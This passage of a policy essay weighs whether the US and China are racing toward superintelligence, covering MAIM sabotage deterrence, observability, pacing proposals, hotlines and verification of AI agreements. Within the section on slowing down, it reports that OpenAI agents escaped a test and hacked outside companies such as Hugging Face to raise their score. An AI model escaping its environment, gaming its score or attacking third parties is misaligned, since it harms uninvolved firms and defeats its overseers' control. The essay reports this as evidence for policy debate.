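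In a joint report from November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) argues that China deliberately promotes its companies' open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, and compares this to the way Huawei's cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America. The committee says that state policy and capital support the effort and that the companies have begun to make money from it. If the committee is right, China is trying to win users, which is a different aim from being first to build superintelligence.

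China could gain a lasting advantage without having the world's best model. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models need less computing power to use well, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect valuable data as they run. This advantage would come from China's physical economy, and American chip controls might not stop it.

### A race for adoption or for superintelligence?

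Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a government with a secret programme might make the same public statements as one without.

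Suppose an American analyst puts the chance that China is secretly racing at 30 per cent. Suppose also that a secret racer would stay silent 90 per cent of the time, and that a government that wasn't racing would always stay silent. China's silence should then lower the analyst's estimate only to about 28 per cent.

A policy is better evidence of a government's aims when it requires a sacrifice. Rhodium Group says Beijing is trying to do without American chips to encourage its own chipmakers. Suppose a government racing to superintelligence would do this 20 per cent of the time, and one that wasn't racing would do it 60 per cent of the time. Learning of the policy should then lower a 30 per cent estimate that China is racing to about 13 per cent. These numbers are made up, but a state that expected superintelligence to decide everything in two years would have little reason to turn down useful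 chips now.

Other behaviour could also help to distinguish the two kinds of race.

| | Race for adoption | Race for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Mostly runs services for factories, offices and consumers | Mostly trains new models and runs automated research |
| Best models | Companies sell access or publish the weights | Labs keep them for their own research |
| Foreign chips | The state may give them up to help domestic industry | The state gets as many as it can |
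| Organization | Many firms compete for customers | The state pools chips and researchers in one or two projects |
| Research staff | They publish and change jobs freely | The state vets them and limits their travel and publications |

On most of these tests, China looks more like it is racing for adoption. Its companies publish many of their best models, and Lin calls their domestic competition "brutal". A state racing to superintelligence would have reason to stop rival firms from splitting a limited supply of chips.

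None of these signs is conclusive. A company that is behind loses little by publishing its weights and may gain users, whatever its long-term aim. A government that expected superintelligence in the 2040s might sensibly give up foreign chips today to build a better chip industry at home. Chinese companies also rented American chips abroad while Beijing promoted domestic ones, and China's armed forces wanted Nvidia's best. The military's interest could be preparation for a race, but armies also want chips for drones, intelligence analysis and planning.

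By the same tests, American labs look more like racers than the US government does. The labs train very large models and use unreleased ones to speed up their own research, as Anthropic has done. The government lets several companies compete and allows chip sales to China. Premise 3 therefore fits the ambitions of American labs better than the policies of either state.

### Can talk of a race start one?

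Some critics think writers such as Aschenbrenner are helping to create the race they describe. These critics draw on securitization, a theory from international relations. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, which permits measures that ordinary politics would not. This works only if someone with enough authority makes the claim and the relevant audience accepts it.

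For example, suppose pollution from a coal plant kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. If a missile fired from the same place killed five people, bombing the launcher would be a serious option. The missile kills fewer people, but everybody treats it as a matter of security.

The political scientist Nathan Sears used this theory in 2023 to study how great powers had responded to threats to all of humanity. His cases included nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming and AI. He found that governments tended to fail when they saw an issue as a matter of national survival rather than human survival. In the 1940s, proposals to put atomic energy under international control failed because governments feared losing an arms race. Governments did better with the ozone hole and, to some extent, with biological weapons.

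Aschenbrenner's essays focus more on the nation than on humanity. By one critic's count, they mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of their seven uses of "existential" are about a race with China, and only one is clearly about the danger of AGI to humanity. The critic worries that a government persuaded by this language would speed up AI development even if no other country were racing it, and would find it hard to slow down later, which Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

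Sears's history doesn't prove that language caused the failures. Distrust between governments may have led them both to talk about national survival and to refuse to cooperate. The ozone hole was also an easier problem, since no country could hope to dominate the others by making more refrigerants. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, governments might race to build it however carefully people described it.

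Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, writes in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he and three co-authors examine technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues cite this paper for the argument that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

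Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. One well-known exaggeration was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and air force officials warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful.

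Business interests also surrounded the commission's 2024 recommendation. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who supported it, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. OpenAI had called for more government funding for AI the week before, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't make them false. The industry is also divided on policy. Nvidia argues for selling chips to China and Anthropic argues for withholding them, and both cite competition with China.

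There is less evidence that American talk of a race has changed what Beijing does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, though they think it hasn't started yet. China's push to make its own chips is partly a response to American export controls, rather than to speeches. That push has led to more chip factories but no known state project to build superintelligence.

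### Planning for a rival that may change its mind

Supporters of racing can accept that China isn't racing today. They argue that a state can't base its security on a rival's present intentions, which are hard to see and can change faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Aschenbrenner argued for racing on the assumption that Beijing would start once AI had improved enough, not that it already had.

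China's control over its companies strengthens this reply. Alibaba already has a roadmap, and the state could adopt it as national policy, move chips between firms and order researchers to stop publishing. Good diplomatic relations might not be very reassuring either. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes the commission's 2026 finding that Beijing continued cyber operations against American infrastructure even as it tried to manage relations with Washington.

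In the trust dilemma, the chance that a rival will change its mind could matter a lot. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, a state had to be at least 82 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. Suppose Washington knew that China wasn't racing, but thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it would start in any given year. The chance that China would still be holding back would be 90 per cent after one year and 81 per cent after two. Because 81 per cent is below the threshold, Washington could not justify a promise to hold back for two years, even if it knew China's present aims perfectly.

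But Washington could hold back until it saw China racing, if it could detect this early enough to respond. New power stations and giant data centres take time to build and are hard to hide. A decision to use existing chips for automated research would be much harder to detect, and an intelligence explosion might leave little time to react. Washington therefore has more reason to prepare in advance if it expects little warning.

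The United States could prepare without racing to build superintelligence. It could protect its model weights, keep its advantage in chips and watch for signs of a Chinese project. Some of these steps could still alarm Beijing, which can't easily tell a cautious lead from an attempt at dominance.

If the United States has to race because China might change its mind, China has at least as good a reason to race already. Chinese planners can see an American president who promises to stay ahead, labs that say superintelligence may be near, and export controls meant to keep China behind.

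## Would rivals sabotage the leader's project?

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to stop the rival instead of building its own. This might cost much less, especially if the state is too far behind to catch up. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the stronger this motive becomes, so anyone who accepts premise 2 should expect rivals to consider attacking the leader's project before it succeeds.

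### Why a state might prefer to fight now

A state attacks preventively because it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptively because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal but a merely preventive one usually isn't.

Suppose two countries are bargaining over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won, so war is worth 30 to each. One country, the leader, is about to build superintelligence, after which its rival could never win. The leader could offer the rival a permanent share of 40 and keep 60, which would leave both better off than a war. But once it had superintelligence, it could take the 40 back. The rival therefore has no reason to trust the offer, and it would do better to fight now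 for an expected 30 than to accept a peace that leaves it with nothing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides understand the situation perfectly.

In his review of the debate for IAPS, Oscar Delaney considers whether the United States could make a believable promise not to use such an advantage. It could, for example, build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or to help create another AI without that safeguard. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to limit itself so strictly. He adds that a country certain of winning might still find it too expensive to subjugate China, because it would lose trade and divert resources from its own growth. A threatened government couldn't count on such restraint, though.

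Mueller observes that fear leads to war only if deterrence also fails, and that deterrence usually holds between great powers because a major war is so obviously destructive. One exception was Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat over AGI would feel similarly desperate. The state in the lead may also have a motive to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

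China might instead let the Americans finish first, steal what it can and put the technology to use faster than they do. An attack would then be counterproductive, since it would stop the research China hoped to copy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also gives theft as one reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because it can't compete in AI as China can.

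### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this motive in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI, and because every state expects this, none will try.

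They argue that rivals would have a reason to intervene whether or not the builder could control its superintelligence. A builder with control might dominate everyone else, while an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone, including the builder's allies.

A rival state's possible responses escalate from espionage, to covertly interfering with a model's training or attacking a lab's computers, to destroying data centres or their power supplies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that all of these are feasible. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

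*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, and that it should be strengthened. Its three authors were more cautious in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to become "the default regime" as nations woke up to the possibility. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing yet expects a sudden defeat.

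Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the threat of sabotage to be stable if states simply improvise. They propose several precautions:

- States should explain in advance which AI projects would provoke them and how their responses would escalate.
- They should learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs consumer services.
- They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
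- They should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a threat.
- They should eventually let each other inspect AI projects, which would make agreements enforceable.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, but the two work quite differently.

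| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What do states try to deter? | A nuclear attack | An attempt to build superintelligence, before anyone uses it as a weapon |
| What can a rival observe? | A missile launch, which is a distinct event | Chips, buildings and power use, but much less of the software |
| Can it carry out its threat in time? | Yes, if enough weapons survive, because it can retaliate after the attack | Only if it acts after the project looks dangerous and before it succeeds |
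| Does its threat survive the other side's first move? | Yes, if some of its weapons are well hidden | Perhaps not, because a superintelligence might block the sabotage |

The last row is one of the main complaints in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary in which Mazarr, Mueller and Iskander Rehman answered the paper the same month. Mazarr later argued more sharply that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the threat of striking first a policy. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could then stop them from acting.

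Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of MAD. Retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked, but sabotage damages the project whoever gets the blame.

This answers the objection about identifying the attacker, but does not explain why the threat of sabotage would make a leader stop. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose sabotage succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A leader that carries on still has a 10 per cent chance of getting superintelligence, which it would give up by halting. If the leader loses only the project when it is sabotaged, it should carry on.

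Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even then. The leader would have to spend money and effort on defences, which would slow its research. If it ignored warnings and rejected talks, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger measures. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes the leader fears something worse than losing its project. MAIM would then depend partly on the threat of punishment, and the leader would have to believe that its rivals would risk a war.

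The leader would also struggle to deter sabotage. Mueller warns that a losing state might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on its opponent. Suppose a follower is four months behind and its sabotage sets the leader back 12 months. If the leader retaliates in kind and sets the follower back six months, the follower ends up two months ahead. To deter such an attack, the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to the follower's AI projects. That threat is harder to believe when the original attack was small, and impossible to carry out if the leader can't tell who was responsible.

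### Can a rival see progress in time?

MAIM requires each side to watch the other closely enough to act at the right moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this may be too difficult. (Hendrycks edits the magazine that published this critique of his own proposal.) The critique makes four arguments:

1. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms, model designs or use of data can matter just as much.
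2. A lab might make a breakthrough and exploit it before a rival understood what had happened.
3. Many labs do the research, often at several sites, so there is too much to watch.
4. Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because a spy who monitors a project can also steal its methods.

DeepSeek illustrates the first problem. The Chinese company's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials and many leading developers. They could track China's chip purchases but had not expected the company to do so much with limited computing power.

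Evidence from 2026 strengthens the criticism. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would probably see far less. An intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips, like the one modelled by Chan and colleagues, wouldn't require new data centres that a satellite could photograph.

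In that model, research still takes more than a year to become ten times faster, which would give rivals some time. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, which would make it useless as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have superintelligence arriving months to years after research is fully automated. The earlier estimates support them on speed, but a rival that took most of that time to notice the change would have little time left to respond.

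With poor information, a state might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, such as a national cloud-computing service for which China had been stockpiling chips. The second mistake could be common even if governments acted rationally. Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, and sabotage would do it 20, including the risk of war. If sabotage is sure to work, it is worthwhile once the state sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is about to succeed. A state that acted at just over 20 per cent would attack a harmless project nearly four times out of five. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent, and a state that acted just above it would still be wrong more often than right.

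A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to make its AI look less capable than it was. Its rival, knowing this, might discount reassuring evidence and be quicker to attack. Inspections could reduce the uncertainty, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept them. Until inspections began, though, states would have to rely on imperfect methods of judging each other's progress.

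### How clear does the red line have to be?

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that the MAIM proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Under those conditions, one side has to state clearly which action will trigger a response, known as a red line, and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it.

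Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a red line. They suggest using an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research and development that produces the next AI, rather than merely assisting people. But labs may move from assistance to full automation gradually, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest. Even a rival that knew exactly how much of a lab's research AI was doing with little supervision would have to decide whether to act at 30, 60 or 90 per cent. Delaney points out that a leader could exploit this by moving in steps too small to provoke an attack.

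On the other hand, states already deter each other with vague threats. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Mueller adds that a precise red line can be a disadvantage, because an opponent can safely go right up to it.

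Vague threats may therefore discourage an all-out bid for superintelligence. They are less suited to stopping a gradual one, because a large cyberattack is a single event that a government can condemn, while automating another few per cent of research is not. A state could use minor sabotage as an early warning and make its limits clearer over time. Delaney thinks this would give both sides time to negotiate, but the leader might mistake the warning for an empty threat or the start of a larger attack.

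### Would sabotage lead to war?

Mazarr writes that he and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research with near paranoia. AI Frontiers describes how this might lead to an attack. A government whose project is doing well expects to be attacked, so it considers attacking first. Its rival can foresee this and has the same incentive.

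Mazarr also doubts that large-scale sabotage is possible without a major war. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's supporters might reply that damaging a few crucial sites could be enough if only a few projects are close to superintelligence, and that covert interference might avoid open conflict. But smaller attacks would delay those projects less.

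Neither side could be sure how much sabotage the other would tolerate. Mueller expects nuclear weapons to discourage a large attack on American or Chinese infrastructure. But some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that commercial data centres can become military targets, but they are weak evidence of whether one nuclear power would bomb another's in peacetime.

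Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states would spy on and misjudge each other, and consider sabotage, even if the practice had no name. In their view, clear warnings and agreed steps might at least make this less chaotic. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", because they regard it as self-defence against a rival seeking total dominance.

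The motive for sabotage would exist even without MAIM. But a government that adopts MAIM as policy also prepares attacks, trains people to carry them out and tries to persuade others that attacking a civilian AI project is legitimate. This might make a deliberate bid for dominance less likely but an attack by mistake more likely. Which effect would be larger depends mainly on how well states can see each other's projects.

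Mueller and Mazarr wrote several of the critiques of MAIM, so the RAND commentary and their later essays aren't independent judgements. Their disagreement with Hendrycks also depends on a forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, which would leave no single moment worth starting a war over. If an intelligence explosion produced such a moment, his argument would be weaker.

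### Could a project survive sabotage?

A leader could protect its AI by strengthening data centres, moving them underground or spreading the work over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would take a lot of time and effort and make the project less competitive. Delaney adds that rivals might catch up while the leader built these defences. The threat of sabotage could therefore slow a project even if no rival attacked it.

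This argument is less convincing if the leader can spread out its work cheaply. Mueller thinks the United States already has some protection because its AI industry is large and varied. An attacker can look for weak points that the defender has missed, but disabling one lab or data centre may leave several others running. Better methods of training one model across many sites would make the industry even harder to stop.

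Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to build on this advantage and deter attacks by making the AI industry resilient enough to ride them out. This is closer to the nuclear strategy of hiding missiles in submarines than MAIM is, because a state that expects to survive an attack has less reason to strike first. But while a submarine preserves the power to retaliate, a protected AI project may go on to give its owner the dominance its rival feared.

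Supporters of MAIM prefer mutual vulnerability for this reason. Delaney says that someone who wanted MAIM to work might even oppose giving labs the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could watch them and wouldn't need to use missiles. Aschenbrenner wants almost the opposite, because he fears that China will steal the model weights, and a lab that foreign spies can easily monitor is also easier to steal from.

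Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would slow American AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack effectively, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. These are one person's guesses, and lowering or raising each by ten percentage points changes the result to 15 or 39 per cent. Still, a one-in-four chance of a delay of six months or more would be a large risk for a country planning to win a race by a few months.

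### A state-led project as a target

The risk would probably be higher if the government pooled its country's chips and researchers in one project. If a country has five labs and an attacker has an even chance of disabling each, the attacker has only a 3 per cent chance of disabling all five, compared with 50 per cent for a single project. This assumes the attempts are independent, and they would be less so if the labs shared a power supply or chip supplier. Five labs with a fifth of the chips each would probably progress more slowly than a single project, so the country would give up some speed for safety from attack.

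A single project would also be easier to watch. Rival states could concentrate their spies on a few sites instead of dozens of companies, and would be less likely to mistake an ordinary cloud service for an attempt to build superintelligence. That might prevent some mistaken attacks and make an inspection agreement easier to design. But if the government had announced that it was building superintelligence to stay ahead of China, China would have little doubt about which project to attack.

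Government control would have some defensive advantages. Officials could order security measures that private companies resist because they slow down work, and an attack on a government site might be more likely to bring retaliation. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's, so Beijing would face a similar choice between making its projects easier to protect and spreading them across more targets.

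The most dangerous time might be while the defences were being built. If Chinese leaders expected that in two years the American project would be too well defended to sabotage, they would have more reason to act before then. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for safety research has a similar problem. A six-month pause during an intelligence explosion would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but it would also give rivals six more months to sabotage the project.

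## What could states do instead of racing?

States that fear superintelligence have alternatives to racing for it or sabotaging each other. The leading country could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rivals could warn each other about accidents, agree to limit how fast AI automates AI research, or ban the development of superintelligence. The more a government gives up under such an agreement, the more it needs to know that the other side is keeping to it.

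### Slowing down alone

The leader can slow down without anyone else's consent, but this helps only if the extra time makes AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, to get a better score, the agents hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

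The United States may not have a year or two to spare. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American lead over China at about eight months. China would catch up if American labs stopped for eight months or worked at half speed for 16, and either way the labs would gain only eight months for safety work. China might take longer if it depends on distilling American models, since it would then have fewer new ones to copy.

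The Institute for Progress wants the United States to lengthen its lead over China first. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise this to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. But China would have to trust that the United States meant to use the time for safety.

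Americans also have reason to check what their labs do with the time. Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

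Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. Labs do sometimes stop on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach had forced the company to pause model training. But a lab loses much less from a short pause after an accident than from a year of deliberately slower progress, when its customers may leave for a lab that doesn't slow down.

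### Hotlines and the talks of 2026

A hotline would require governments only to report certain accidents quickly. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack, and an early warning could prevent retaliation. For this to work, the lab would have to notice the escape and tell its government. Beijing would also have to believe the warning, even though a government that had ordered an attack could use the same hotline to call it an accident.

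In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the notifications when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that week, the White House announced both the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose.

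In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods could help both sides even if neither trusts the other, because each can try them out on its own models.

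Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted by Rediff (2026), Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

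Bessent's wording varied. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both that people should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets once an operation had begun. Either version would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't tell whether an officer considered an order or merely approved the software's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice unless clear limits define which decisions belong to people.

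The understanding also does not slow the development of superintelligence. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips the same week.

Amodei had proposed going further at the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that he wanted countries to begin with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system.

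### Agreeing on a pace

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

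Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. His plan starts with the evaluators described above. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI improves. They would need government support because competition law restricts some of this coordination between rival firms. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and verify that everyone complied. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he didn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

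*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. It proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people.

The Institute for Progress defines pacing in more detail. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a lab crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers into safety work, defences against misuse, or products that spread existing AI. AI might still improve much faster than it did in 2026. The aim would be to prevent weekly or daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

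Under such an agreement, each country would have to check how the other's labs were using their chips and how much of their research was done by AI alone. Both are hard to measure, even for evaluators with the access METR had at Anthropic. A lab could also describe research as product development, since a better coding assistant is both a product and a research tool. And if progress became ten times faster, labs could make what used to be a decade of progress between yearly inspections.

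### What inspectors could see

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement on AI. It usually starts with chips, because they are physical objects, a few companies make them, and large data centres use many of them together. The table lists the main methods, most of which appear in work by the Institute for Progress or by Katzke and Futerman.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
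|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Large data centres, and whether they are running | What the chips are computing, and small or scattered sites |
| Chip sales records and location checks | How many chips a country has bought, and where they are | Smuggled chips, and chips the country makes secretly |
| Power meters inside data centres | The probable type of work, such as training a model | The purpose of the work, and work disguised to look like something else |
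| Rerunning a sample of computations | Whether a data centre did the work it declared | Work on chips that nobody declared |
| Inspectors inside labs | Methods, safety practices and the share of research done by AI | Anything staff successfully hide |
| Informants and spies | Secret sites and a government's intentions | Projects run by a few loyal people |

A power meter can help distinguish chips that are training a model from chips that are answering customers' questions. When thousands of chips train one model, they work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. When they answer questions, their power use follows the customers' working day. A cheat could hide the pattern by running meaningless calculations.

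Spot checks work more like an audit. Suppose inspectors rerun a random 1 per cent of a data centre's jobs and compare the results with what its owner declared. If the owner needs to run 100 forbidden jobs, the inspectors have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and if it needs to run 300, the chance rises to 95 per cent. But spot checks cannot find jobs run in a secret data centre. The Institute for Progress therefore wants intelligence agencies to track where foreign countries keep large numbers of chips, much as they track nuclear material.

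Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets that an enemy could use. This problem is acute in AI, where an inspector who learns how a lab trains its models could pass the method to their own government. One proposed solution is to let an AI system examine the lab's records, report only whether the lab has broken the agreement, and then erase its memory, though both governments would have to trust that system.

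None of the new technical methods is ready, and the Institute for Progress says that, on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. A reliable agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A shutdown is easy to verify, but it also stops useful work. The institute therefore warns that, without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

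Verification can help even if it is imperfect. The state in the earlier example had to be 82 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. Suppose it starts out 70 per cent sure, and inspectors would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the state should be 92 per cent sure, which is enough. If they would catch a cheat only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing would raise the state's confidence to just 74 per cent, and it should still race.

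### Can anyone tell a superintelligence project from a business?

Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about verification in 2024 because they expected a superintelligence project to look different from most civilian AI. They used a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman thought AI in general met neither condition, so a treaty covering all of it was unlikely to succeed. They thought superintelligence met both, because building it would take the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy could depend on it before it existed.

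This describes a secret government project in the desert better than the situation of late 2026, in which commercial labs are trying to automate AI research. These labs use the same buildings and chips, and often the same models, for research and for their customers. According to the Institute for Progress, leading AI companies already use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. It is therefore normal for a huge data centre to do mostly development work, and a satellite photograph of one is weak evidence of whether the company is close to superintelligence.

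Automated research may look even more like normal business than training does. An AI doing research spends much of its time reading, reasoning and writing code, as a paying customer's AI assistant does. A meter could still detect large training runs and perhaps many of the experiments. But if a lab switched a million AI assistants from working on customers' software to working on its own, the chips might use electricity in much the same way.

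The second test has also become harder to pass. Nobody depends on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, but many people depend on the models and data centres that might produce it. An order to stop would affect those users, and inspectors might see their data.

Katzke and Futerman recognized part of this problem. They warned in a footnote that control would become harder if labs could train superintelligence across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. A software-driven intelligence explosion would produce such algorithms.

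A weaker version of their claim holds. Only a few companies have enough chips for a serious attempt, so a rival can probably work out who could build superintelligence, even if it can't tell who is trying. Governments could make attempts easier to detect by requiring labs to do automated research in separate, metered data centres. Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest keeping large training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. Labs would probably resist separate data centres because they could no longer move chips freely between research and customers.

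### A verified moratorium

The most ambitious option is to stop developing superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban but did not explain how governments would enforce it.

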